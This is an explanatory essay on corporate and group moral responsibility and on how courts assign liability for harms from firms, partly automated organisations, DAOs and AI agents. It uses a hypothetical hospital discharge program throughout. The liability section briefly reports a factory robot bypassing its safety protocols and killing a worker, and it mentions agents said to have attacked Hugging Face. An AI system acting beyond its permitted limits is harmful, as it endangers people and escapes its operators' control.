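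An agent can, however, be responsible for an act without directly controlling the body that carries it out. A man who pays an arsonist to burn down his shop is responsible for the fire even if he is abroad when it starts. Velasquez could reply that the man used his own body to make the payment, whereas a hospital has no body. But the man is responsible mainly because the fire carried out his plan, and how he paid hardly matters. Velasquez's objection therefore depends on the claim that a corporation can't have a plan of its own.

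Pettit's example of a committee that imposed a pay cut every member opposed is a difficult case for that claim. Velasquez could say that each member intended to follow the voting rule and did so. If the rule was reasonable and the result was terrible, he would have to call the result a misfortune. That conclusion is hard to accept in a case like the ferry disaster, but this doesn't show that it is false.

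### Whether blame requires feeling

The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall objects that blame presupposes a capacity for emotion, because people who blame someone for a wrong expect her to be able to feel guilty about it. A corporation has no emotions, so on this view it is not a suitable target of blame, however well it reasons.

List accepts that organisations feel nothing. He argues that consciousness appears to require massive, rapid internal feedback like that of the human cortex, and organisations lack this. He allows one imaginary exception, adapted from the philosopher Ned Block, in which each member of a huge population acts as one neuron and the internet links them into something like a brain. Because groups lack consciousness, List thinks they do not matter for their own sake and have no moral rights except those that serve other beings. He still thinks they can be responsible, so he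 has to reject Sepinwall's link between blame and feeling.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue against that link in "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017). They think guilt matters because of the role it plays in an agent's thought and conduct, and that a corporation can have a state that plays the same role without any inner experience. A person who feels guilty recognises that she did wrong, keeps thinking about it, and tries to repair the damage and behave better. The hospital could record that it wronged the 40 patients, tell them so, keep the matter on its agenda, and change the cut-off at some loss to itself.

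Fear of a lawsuit might produce much the same conduct. To tell the difference, the investigator could look at how the hospital treated patients who didn't know anything had gone wrong. If it told them anyway, that would be fairly good evidence of something like guilt.

A public apology is weaker evidence. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* describes the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. When the final report came out in May 2024, the Prime Minister and the chief executive of NHS England apologised on behalf of the state and the health service. But the report also found a pervasive cover-up, which is nearly the opposite of what guilt should produce. Still, Björnsson and Hess need only show that an organisation has the capacity for something like guilt, and a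 person who has that capacity but covers up her wrong is, if anything, more to blame.

Some philosophers agree that blame requires something like feeling but think that a group acquires it from its members. The hospital's guilt would then consist partly of the guilt that its staff feel about what it did. People who accept this view but deny that groups have moral rights need to explain why feeling acquired from members is enough for blame but not for rights.

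Much of the dispute arises because people mean different things by blame. Some mean a demand that the hospital admit a wrong and reform, which it can do without feeling anything. But if blaming the hospital means saying it deserves to suffer, Sepinwall is right that an agent that can't suffer is the wrong target. The investigator can safely conclude that the hospital did wrong and ought to acknowledge it, without claiming that it deserves to suffer.

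### Group agents and AI systems

If a hospital can be a moral agent without being human, perhaps a machine can be one too. List describes group agents as a special kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. Both are goal-directed agents that are not human, and he thinks they raise similar questions about whether people can always answer for what these agents do and whether the agents themselves can reason about right and wrong.

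List also sees a difference between a hospital and an AI system. People make up a hospital, so its judgements depend on theirs, but people usually only design an AI system and put it into operation. He compares the designers to parents, who are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. The comparison doesn't fit the bed program well, because the company chose the cut-off rule and the program cannot reconsider it.

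List thinks electronic hardware does not in principle prevent a system from meeting the conditions for responsibility, but he did not claim in 2021 that any AI system met them. Programs that can discuss moral reasons fluently have since become common, so asking whether a machine can state a moral judgement is now less important than asking whether that judgement guides what it does.

As with firms, List thinks society should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility, with money or insurance behind them. Engineers could write moral rules into a system, which would make its conduct easier to verify in advance, but moral norms are very hard to write down completely. They could also train it on many examples of good decisions, which might capture human judgement better but would make its reliability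 harder to check. He also supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to give such systems a recorder like an aircraft's, so that investigators can reconstruct their decisions after an accident.

The option of relying on legal representatives weakens List's condition a good deal, because a licence granted on that basis could ensure that somebody always pays but leave nobody to blame. A company can agree to pay for whatever its program does, but it can't make itself morally at fault by agreement. List quotes Sparrow's complaint that it would be unfair to hold an officer entirely responsible for the actions of an autonomous weapon he had no control over.

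Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be morally responsible, ultimately through their members, but they do not think AI systems can be.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks why machines should differ from companies, which aren't human either. One possible answer is that designers fix a machine's ultimate aims, so its choices express their purposes even when it works out the details itself. A company, by contrast, consists of people with their own motives who can question its aims.

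Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä make a related argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They hold that even a robot with every capacity for moral agency would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of its history. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy. In one of Mele's examples, a dean wants a relaxed philosopher to work as hard as her most driven colleague, so the dean has brainwashers give her that colleague's values overnight. The two women now reason and act alike, but only the driven colleague acts on those values autonomously, because she developed them herself.

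Founders also give companies their aims, often in a written charter, so this objection may apply to companies too. List reports that Hakli and Mäkelä argue against the moral responsibility of collectives as well as robots. Someone who thinks companies can be responsible can reply that a company's members can examine the founders' aims and change them. At the hospital, for example, doctors and directors could decide that avoiding readmissions matters more than freeing beds. That defence works only while people with the power to revise the hospital's aims remain part of it. It could also support holding a machine responsible, if the machine really could examine and reject what its designers wanted.

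### When machines do the judging

Storrs-Fox studies groups whose members include both people and AI agents. He expects many of the most important group agents to become mixed in this way, or to be replaced by mixed ones, fairly soon. He thinks an agent can deserve blame only if it has some moral understanding. A dog that dirties a carpet has none, and many philosophers think current and near-future AI systems have none either. A company made up of people has moral understanding through its members, just as Boeing builds planes through its members.

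A company doesn't lose its moral understanding when AI agents take over some of its posts, because the remaining people can still supply it. But Storrs-Fox argues that a group is to blame for an act only if it could apply its moral understanding to that act, which requires people to play an appropriate role in bringing the act about. On this view, a hospital with a thoughtful ethics committee would not be to blame for a discharge policy that AI agents made and carried out entirely without people.

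Storrs-Fox argues that the people in a mixed group often won't form a smaller group agent that could be blamed instead of the whole. The left-handed employees of a company have no shared goals or decisions apart from the company's, and they wouldn't gain any if AI agents replaced all their right-handed colleagues. Similarly, the nurses and directors who remained at a mostly automated hospital might coordinate only through its AI agents. The mixed hospital would then be the only group agent that anyone could blame.

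He leaves open exactly which roles people have to fill, and this matters a great deal in practice. Imagine that the hospital automates in stages after January:

- In January, the program gives advice, nurses discharge patients, and the committee decides how the hospital uses the program.
- With automatic discharges, the program sends patients home itself, but the committee still sets the cut-off and reviews the results.
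- With automatic rules, AI agents also set the cut-off and review the results. People only care for patients and approve a yearly budget.
- With no people, AI agents hold every post.

The table shows, for each stage, whether the hospital could be to blame for an unsafe discharge. The answers are inferences from these philosophers' arguments, because none of the philosophers discusses this sequence.

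| View | January | Automatic discharges | Automatic rules | No people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velasquez: only members originate acts | No | No | No | No |
| Sepinwall: blame requires feeling | No | No | No | No |
| Members supply the feeling | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if staff feel guilty about the policy | No |
| Porter and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Designers fix a machine's motives | Yes | Yes | No, unless people can still revise the hospital's aims | No |
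| Storrs-Fox | Yes | Only if setting the cut-off is an appropriate role | Probably not | No, unless AI agents can grasp moral matters |
| Björnsson and Hess | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hospital can still have an equivalent of guilt | The same |
| Pettit and List | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hospital can still make moral judgements and act on them | The same |

List and Storrs-Fox disagree most clearly about automatic rules. List grants that an organisation may respond to moral reasons only because its human members do, but he thinks some other mechanism could also make it respond to them. To test this, the investigator could give the AI agents a moral reason that none of their instructions mentions, such as evidence that the cut-off endangers patients who live alone. If the agents changed the rule and could explain why it had been unfair, List would have some evidence that the hospital still made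 moral judgements, but a good explanation without the change would not be evidence of this.

On Storrs-Fox's view, a hospital might avoid blame for its most dangerous decisions by removing people from them. He concludes that companies and regulators should make sure people hold the right positions in mixed groups. He also thinks there will often be reason to require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of such groups, so that a group can be responsible for what they do.

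Even without such a requirement, people would have decided to hand over the rules. If the committee voted in March to let AI agents set the cut-off, and ignored what had happened in January, the investigator could blame the hospital for that vote when things went wrong the next winter. That would be harder ten years later, after the AI agents had rewritten the rules many times and everyone who voted had left.

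## How courts attribute acts and knowledge to a firm

To convict a hospital or order it to pay, a court has to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the hospital's, but not whether the hospital deserves moral blame. American, English and Australian lawyers have developed several rules for attributing acts and knowledge to a firm. Most of these rules work well only when somebody in the firm knew what was going on.

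### Answering for employees

Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, liable for a wrong that another commits while acting for it. If a nurse carelessly sends home a patient with an obvious fever, the patient can claim damages from the hospital. The patient must prove that the nurse was at fault and that she was doing her job at the time. The hospital is liable even if it trained her well and even if she disobeyed its orders.

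In *New York Central R. R. v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court extended this rule to crime. The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the period, and federal law prohibited secret discounts. Its traffic managers agreed to refund 5 cents to a Detroit dealer who might otherwise have shipped his sugar by water. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the company $108,000.

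The company objected that the fine punished innocent stockholders, and that neither they nor the directors had authorised a crime. The US Supreme Court replied that the managers had authority to set rates, so their knowledge and purposes could count as the company's. It called this "only a step farther" than the civil rule. Its main reason was that Congress had been unable to stop the discounts by punishing individuals while the railroads kept the business. The Court accepted that a corporation cannot commit some crimes, but did not list them.

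The rule can be harsh on a careful employer, because one employee's crime may be enough to convict the firm. It also does little about emergent harm, since the prosecutor must still show that an employee committed the offence with the required state of mind. This was easy to show in the railroad's case, because the managers had arranged the discounts by letter.

### The directing mind

English judges were less willing to convict a company for what its employees did. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. In September 1969 a Tesco shop in Northwich advertised washing powder at a shilling below the normal price. When the reduced packs ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with full-price ones and did not tell the manager, Mr Clement. Clement did not check the shelf but wrote in his daily record that all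 the special offers were in order. A pensioner who was charged full price complained, and the magistrates fined Tesco £25.

The prosecutor did not have to prove that Tesco meant to mislead anyone. Tesco could still escape conviction by showing that another person was at fault and that the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The appeal therefore depended on whether Clement's carelessness counted as Tesco's own.

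Lord Reid, one of the judges, called a company's personality a legal fiction. A company has no mind or hands, so it needs living people to act. Some only act *for* the company, but others act *as* the company, and if one of those has a guilty mind, the company is guilty. He put the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers in the second group, along with anyone the board has given full discretion to act independently. Clement was not in it, because he took orders from a branch inspector who was himself three levels below the board, and Tesco won its appeal.

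To convict a company under the directing-mind rule, a prosecutor usually has to find one person near the top who had the whole guilty state of mind. This favours large firms, because the owner of a single shop probably knows what is on his shelves, but the directors of a company with hundreds of shops don't. The prosecution warned the judges that the more remote the owner, the less likely a conviction would be. Hansard (1971), the record of debates in Parliament, shows an MP making a similar complaint less than six weeks after the judgment. The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the law.

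Lord Reid answered that Clement was the equivalent of a small shopkeeper and could be prosecuted himself. That is a fair answer when a manager has been careless, but it doesn't help when a harm results from the work of many people, none of whom did anything bad enough to prosecute.

### Senior managers

The UK Parliament has since widened the group of people whose crimes count as a company's. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, a company has been liable since 26 December 2023 for economic crimes committed by its senior managers. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this liability to all offences. It came into force on 29 June 2026, as the law firm Willkie reports in *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

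Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how they should be managed. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that the test is how much influence the person really has over decisions, so a job title does not settle the matter. Clement, who ran one shop out of hundreds, might still not qualify, but a regional director probably would.

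The prosecutor must prove that a senior manager committed an offence while acting within her actual or apparent authority. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the company authorised the offence or knew about it, as the legal publisher Mondaq points out. Prosecutors can also still use the older directing-mind rule.

Good procedures are no defence for a company whose senior manager commits a crime in its name, according to Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*. Osborne Clarke adds that the company can be guilty even when it is the victim of the manager's crime. Yet a badly run company may escape liability because nobody senior ever learned enough to commit a crime.

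### Pooled knowledge

Some American courts add together what different employees know. The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a decision of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, gave a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

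The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew through their work. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work, so the parts together make up what the company knows.

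The jury could find that the bank had acted wilfully only if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties; adding up what employees knew was not enough. The judge told jurors to consider how the bank had trained its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings.

The jury convicted the bank, but two former head tellers and McDonough were acquitted. Despite the acquittals, the evidence suggests that an individual was also at fault. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew a withdrawal was reportable and deliberately did not report it because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury could have attributed that head teller's knowledge to the bank without combining it with what other employees knew. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for convicting a firm in which nobody knew enough than the example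 of A, B and C suggests.

The bank's objection is also a good criticism of pooled knowledge in general. Suppose three clerks each know one number of a safe's three-number combination and have never shared them. None of them can open the safe, and it would be strange to say that their firm knows how. List and Pettit's conditions for agency support the objection, since facts that nobody has combined cannot guide the firm's actions. The firm could have combined them, but failing to do so is carelessness, which the criminal law usually treats as less serious than knowing wrongdoing.

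Defenders of pooled knowledge reply that without it, a firm could avoid liability by keeping its employees ignorant of one another's work. That danger is real, but it seems more accurate to convict such a firm of deliberately avoiding knowledge, as the test of flagrant indifference allows, than to pretend that it had the knowledge. English courts have refused to add up employees' knowledge.

### Fault in the organisation

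Another approach is to look for fault in how a firm is run. Australia's federal Criminal Code does this partly through the idea of corporate culture. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, part of a guide for lawyers, sets out the rules for offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. The prosecutor must prove that the company authorised or permitted the offence, which she can do in any of these ways:

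- The board committed, authorised or permitted the offence.
- A manager senior enough to represent the company's policy did so. The company has a defence if it took proper care to prevent this.
- The company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence.
- The company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

"Culture" includes attitudes and practices as well as written policies. A prosecutor could therefore rely on evidence that employees reasonably expected a senior manager to approve of the offence, even if the company's handbook prohibited it.

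The law professor Eric Colvin thinks a bad culture can be enough even when no individual had a guilty mind. The Attorney-General's Department disagrees and gives the example of a building company whose neglect of safety leads a crane driver to breach safety standards and kill a colleague. The company could be guilty of manslaughter, but if neglecting safety also counted as an intention to kill, nothing would distinguish manslaughter from murder. The department concludes that someone, such as the crane driver, must have had the intention. This reading seems right. It means that the culture rules let a prosecutor rely on a junior employee's guilty mind, but she must still show that some individual had one.

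Under the provision in the Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence*, a company can be negligent even if no individual was, because the court can consider all its employees' conduct together. Poor management or supervision is evidence of negligence. So is the lack of an adequate system for getting information to the people who need it, according to Global Compliance News. The failure must be serious, but the prosecutor need not prove that anyone knew of the risk, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Division 12*.

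The UK has a similar rule for deaths. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior management's role must be a substantial element in the breach, but the prosecutor does not have to show that any one manager was grossly negligent. The jury may also consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged the failure.

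These rules are harder to apply than a rule about one guilty employee. In 2019 Australia's Attorney-General, citing the complexity of the federal rules, asked the Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) to review them. Kerr, in *Caught in the Act*, argues that existing approaches do not easily fit the ways banks act, including through collective decisions, computer programs and patterns of behaviour.

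### Three employees with one fact each

To compare the rules, suppose three junior employees of the hospital each know one fact. A technician knows that the cut-off drops when the wards are full. A ward clerk knows that nurses are too busy in January to question the program's advice. A records officer knows that patients who score just below the usual cut-off often become seriously ill if they go home. Together, these facts show that the program will be dangerous in January, but the three have never discussed them. The hospital sends a patient home, and he dies.

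Suppose also that it is a crime to knowingly put a patient in serious danger. The table shows whether the hospital would be guilty under each rule. It also shows the result if a nurse or the director of operations had known all three facts and still sent the patient home or ordered his discharge.

| Rule | Nobody knew all three facts | A nurse knew them all | The director of operations knew them all |
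|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability for crime (US) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Directing mind (UK) | No | No | Only if she was senior enough to act as the hospital |
| Senior manager (UK) | No | No | Yes |
| Pooled knowledge (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | No, unless Colvin is right | Yes, if the hospital's culture tolerated it | Yes, unless the hospital took proper care to prevent it |

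If nobody knew all three facts, the hospital is clearly guilty only if the court pools what different people knew. If the crime had to be wilful, the prosecutor would also need evidence such as ignored warnings or a refusal to investigate.

A prosecution for negligence would have a better chance, because the lack of communication that defeats most of the other cases would help to prove negligence. Under the Australian rule, the prosecutor could argue that the hospital introduced a program affecting every ward and gave nobody the job of collecting reports about it. Under the UK's 2007 Act, she would make much the same argument but would also have to show that senior managers played a substantial part in the failure. The committee's decision to rely on a summer trial would be good evidence of this if its members counted as senior management. The Act would not apply if the patient had survived.

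His family might also sue for damages. To rely on vicarious liability, they would have to show that a particular employee had been careless. They could also argue that the hospital had breached its own duty to run a safe discharge system.

Negligence rules therefore suit emergent harms best, because they allow a court to find fault in an arrangement when no individual is guilty. Their main danger is that courts may judge with hindsight. After the patient's death, the three facts obviously belong together, but the hospital's staff also knew thousands of facts that turned out not to matter. A hospital with a reasonable system for reporting problems could still have missed this combination, and it should not be guilty just for missing it.

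### Whether convictions are evidence of moral agency

Convicting a company of a crime does not show that it is a moral agent, because a change in the law can affect whether a company is guilty without changing its ability to judge right and wrong. For example, if a regional director in England had threatened a witness on her company's behalf on 28 June 2026, the company might well not have been guilty, but section 250 would have applied if she had done it a day later.

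The reasons judges give do not depend on moral agency either. In the railroad case, the court argued that Congress could not stop secret discounts without fining the railroads themselves, which is a good reason to fine them whether or not they can understand why the discounts were wrong. The directing-mind rule even fits Velasquez's view that only a corporation's members originate its acts, because under that rule the guilty mind always belongs to a person.

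Negligence verdicts are closer to what Pettit and List have in mind, since a jury can find an organisation at fault without finding any of its members at fault. But the jury only has to decide whether the organisation fell below a standard, not whether the organisation could understand moral reasons for meeting it.

Evidence at trial showed that Tesco gave its managers a half-day course on the law about misleading prices, sent them notices about it and had inspectors visit every week. These precautions show that a company can learn a rule and organise hundreds of people to follow it, which is part of the control Pettit requires. They don't show that Tesco cared whether it misled customers, because a wish to avoid prosecution would also explain them.

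The Bank of New England learned in August 1984 that law-enforcement agencies were investigating McDonough's withdrawals, and its branch manager and head teller were told that they were reportable. The bank still took nine months to file the reports. That delay is better evidence than the conviction of whether the bank could respond to reasons, but to interpret it we would first need to know whether senior people ignored the warning or never received it.

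## Liability for systems that mix people and machines

Courts attribute acts and knowledge to a firm from what its people did and knew, which is hard when a program made the decision. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, which quickly settled with her family. In 2015 an assembly robot at an American car plant bypassed its safety protocols, entered an area it was supposed to stay out of, and crushed the head of a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he couldn't simply argue that one of them had killed her. He had to find some earlier carelessness that had indirectly caused her death. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) uses both deaths to argue that a firm should sometimes count as having acted when its program did.

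### A firm's programs as part of the firm

Diamantis proposes that a firm acts through a program if it has substantial control over the program and claims substantial benefits from it. He takes both conditions from the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts, which covers only acts done within the job and at least partly for the firm's benefit. Control matters because a firm that can test, monitor, change and switch off a program can prevent harm, and liability gives it a reason to. Benefit matters because it is fair for whoever takes the profits to bear the losses.

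In Holbrook's case, much would depend on whether Ventra Ionia, the company that used the robot, could have modified it, overridden it or shut it down. If another company had those powers, her husband could sue that company instead. If no company had them, he could still rely on the ordinary rule for employers, because someone at Ventra Ionia had authorised using a robot without these safeguards.

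The hospital and its supplier would probably both qualify. The supplier wrote the cut-off rule and earned a fee, while the hospital could suspend the program and had more beds available because of it. Diamantis admits that shared control makes his test expensive to apply and its results hard to predict. He still prefers it to a fixed threshold, because firms would divide up their powers and profits to stay just below the threshold. Strict liability for every harm a program causes would also require a court to decide whose program it was.

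The test settles only whether the firm acted. For offences that require knowledge or intent, Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* borrows the philosophical idea that a person's mind can include outside aids, such as a calculator or a card index, and applies it to the programs a firm thinks with. *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, also by Diamantis, describes the practical rule as parity. If a firm uses programs in roles that employees would otherwise fill, a court should treat it as having the same state of mind as a firm whose employees behaved the same way. For example, if a lender's staff rejected black applicants in a pattern that would convince a court the lender meant to discriminate, the court should find the same intent in a lender whose program produced that pattern. Without such a rule, Diamantis argues, firms have a reason to automate before they have tested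 their programs properly, because a program's misconduct is safer for them than an employee's.

Parity removes the advantage of using a machine, but it doesn't address harms that would have escaped liability even if people had done the machine's work. If clerks with paper charts had applied the same falling cut-off at the hospital, the technician, the ward clerk and the records officer would still each have known only one fact, and nobody would have been aware of the danger.

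Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, uses control and benefit to decide which programs count as a firm's employees. The firm would then be liable for harms the programs cause, as it is for harms caused by its human staff. Victims could use a large body of existing law, but Diamantis points out that under this law there is nothing to attribute to the firm when each employee is innocent. The same would be true if ten programs caused harm together but each did something harmless.

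Courts would also need evidence of what a partly automated firm knew. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that auditors could record and courts could examine. Such a measure would have to settle whether a firm knew the contents of a report that its program could have retrieved in a second but that nobody asked for. Counting the report as knowledge would come close to treating what the firm could have found out as something it already knew.

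### Intention in the way a firm works

The law professor Elise Bant looks for a firm's state of mind in how it operates, whether people or machines do the work. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) calls this model Systems Intentionality. In her view, a firm's everyday systems, policies and practices both reveal its intentions and embody them. A court can therefore study the system without first finding a guilty employee.

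The High Court of Australia came close to this position in August 2024 in *Productivity Partners v ACCC*, in which the country's consumer regulator sued a company trading as Captain Cook College. Students paid for the college's online courses with government loans, which they owed if they were still enrolled on a date called the first census. Recruiters worked on commission, so they had a reason to sign up people who were unsuitable or did not understand what they were joining. The college used to telephone new students to check their enrolment and withdraw students it could not contact, but in September 2015 it abolished both safeguards to reverse a fall in enrolments.

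The college had good evidence of what would happen. Another firm, Sero, ran an online campus on its behalf without withdrawing such students. An investigation in November 2014 found that about 85% of Sero's students had passed their first census date without ever using the online learning system.

Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that the judges unanimously found that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory. They agreed less on the reasoning. Justice Gordon, citing Bant, wrote that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems" and argued that a system can imply knowledge. A predatory business, for example, makes money only if vulnerable customers exist and it succeeds in exploiting them, so a firm that runs one can hardly claim not to know about such customers. Justice Edelman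 took a similar approach and said it removes the need for evidence about responsible individuals.

Bant calls the court's endorsement partial and constrained. She counts Gordon and Edelman as clear supporters, and thinks Justices Steward and Beech-Jones arguably adopted Gordon's analysis. She says neither Gordon nor Edelman confined the reasoning to the consumer law, though later judges could, because that law expressly covers a "system of conduct".

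The case also shows that courts still ask who knew what. To decide whether the chief executive, Mr Wills, was an accessory, Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot examined what he had personally known and when, including a discussion of the Sero figures in December 2014. A lower court had found him knowingly involved only from November 2015, because he had not appreciated the full consequences of the changes. Gageler and Jagot held that his involvement began in September, because he did not need to know the full consequences. According to Sprintlaw, the Federal Court imposed substantial penalties on the college, its parent company and a senior figure in 2025.

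Bant would extend the model to groups of companies that work together as one system. A court could infer the parent company's intentions from how the group operates while still treating each company as a separate legal person. In YourLifeChoices' *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, she also expects the decision to affect wrongdoing that firms commit through AI.

The hospital would be a harder case than the college. Its discharge system frees beds even if nobody goes home too early, so the hospital could run it without knowing it was dangerous. But suppose a senior doctor had been checking every patient the program marked, and the hospital ended those checks in December because they kept too many beds full. A court could then infer, much as it did with the college, that the hospital had accepted the risk. It could draw the same inference if the hospital ran the system unchanged the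 following winter, with 40 early discharges on record.

Inferring intent is less reliable when the system includes a program that learns. A college might use a program to increase enrolments, and the program might learn to target people who don't read contracts because they are the easiest to enrol. The college would have chosen the goal but not the method. If its managers kept the program once they could see who was enrolling, that would be evidence of intent. Before then, the better charge would be that they had failed to check.

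### Separate rules for algorithms, associations and crowds

The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner doubt that one rule can cover all these cases. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they match the rule to how people and machines work together.

One proposal is that when someone delegates a task to a single algorithm, the law would treat the algorithm as a legal agent for that limited purpose. The person or firm using it would be liable if its decision fell below the required standard, even if no human was careless. For example, if the bed program discharged patients by itself, a court would judge its decisions by the standard for discharging patients, and the hospital would be liable for any that fell short.

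When people and algorithms are so closely involved in a decision that nobody can separate their contributions, Beckers and Teubner treat the association between them as the actor. The victim can claim from the firm at its centre, which can recover shares from the other participants. This fits the wards in January fairly well. The patients would sue the hospital, which would divide the cost with the supplier according to how much each had controlled and gained.

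Interconnected algorithms may form no association and have no centre. For example, trading programs that belong to hundreds of firms might react to one another and cause a crash. Beckers and Teubner propose that a regulator define a pool of participants who share the risk, and that a fund to which the industry contributes pay the victims.

They come closer than Diamantis to treating a mixed group as responsible, because on their view the association itself can be the wrongdoer. But liability still ultimately falls on people and firms that have money. The categories are also hard to use, since a victim may have to find out how the machines were connected before she knows whom to claim from. A fund that charged every member the same amount would give a careless firm little reason to improve.

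### Organisations run by votes and code

Courts have already dealt with decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO issues tokens that let their holders vote on how to run it, and programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, carry out many of its transactions. Some DAOs never registered as companies, so it was unclear whether anyone could sue them.

In *CFTC v Ooki DAO*, the defendant was the organisation itself. Two founders had set up a company that offered leveraged trades in digital assets without the registration American law required. In 2021 the company handed control to the DAO's token holders. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, settled with the founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO on the same day. It served the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

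A federal court in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. In June 2023 it entered judgment against the DAO, imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. Nobody had appeared to defend the DAO, so the court accepted the regulator's allegations without a trial.

The CFTC defined the members as the token holders who had voted. The judgment did not order any of them to pay, but in its settlement with the founders the CFTC had said that members could be personally liable for the association's debts. CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that this would punish people for taking part in governance. Under the CFTC's definition, someone who voted against a risky proposal would be a member, but someone who bought a million tokens and ignored the risk would not.

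*Samuels v Lido DAO* put large investors at risk of liability as well. Lido runs a service that lets people earn rewards on the cryptocurrency ether. Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido's own tokens and sued the DAO and four investment firms, claiming that the sale of the tokens had broken securities law. In November 2024 a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, ruled that Samuels had alleged enough for Lido to count as a general partnership. Chhabria let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly go ahead because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido, but he dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures.

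The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so Samuels still had to prove his allegations. It was still alarming for investors, because each member of a general partnership can be liable for all its debts. Since July 2024, Wyoming has offered decentralised non-profit associations a legal form that protects their members from this liability and allows the associations to own property and be sued. In 2025 the token holders of Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, voted to adopt it.

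Both courts rejected the idea that an organisation could escape a lawsuit by running on code. Each organisation could be sued because the people in it had voted, invested or taken part for a common purpose, using the code to do business. If programs alone made the decisions and nobody held a vote, a court could not use the same reasoning to find an association or a partnership.

### The law in December 2026

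California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. The law does not make anyone liable by itself. A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

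The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products. Under the new rules, software, including AI, is a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely.

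The directive protects individuals, not businesses. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work at all. The 40 patients could not claim under the directive, because the hospital installed its program too early. Patients made ill by a similar program that reached the market in 2027 could. In either case, the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of treating the patients again.

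A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who have to prove fault. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

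American lawyers mostly rely on older rules too. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes a discussion of rogue AI agents at the Congressional Internet Caucus on October 13, 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said that a negligence claim could succeed if a company owed a duty of care and its lack of precautions caused the injury. He added that the commission could also pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, and that lawyers would go after the company rather than the model. Cases are harder when, for example, several parties have modified an open-source model. Panelists also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

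### One loss from three companies' agents

Rieke's advice is less useful when several companies' agents cause harm together. Srinivasan describes a chain in which company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's agent, and the harm comes from their interaction.

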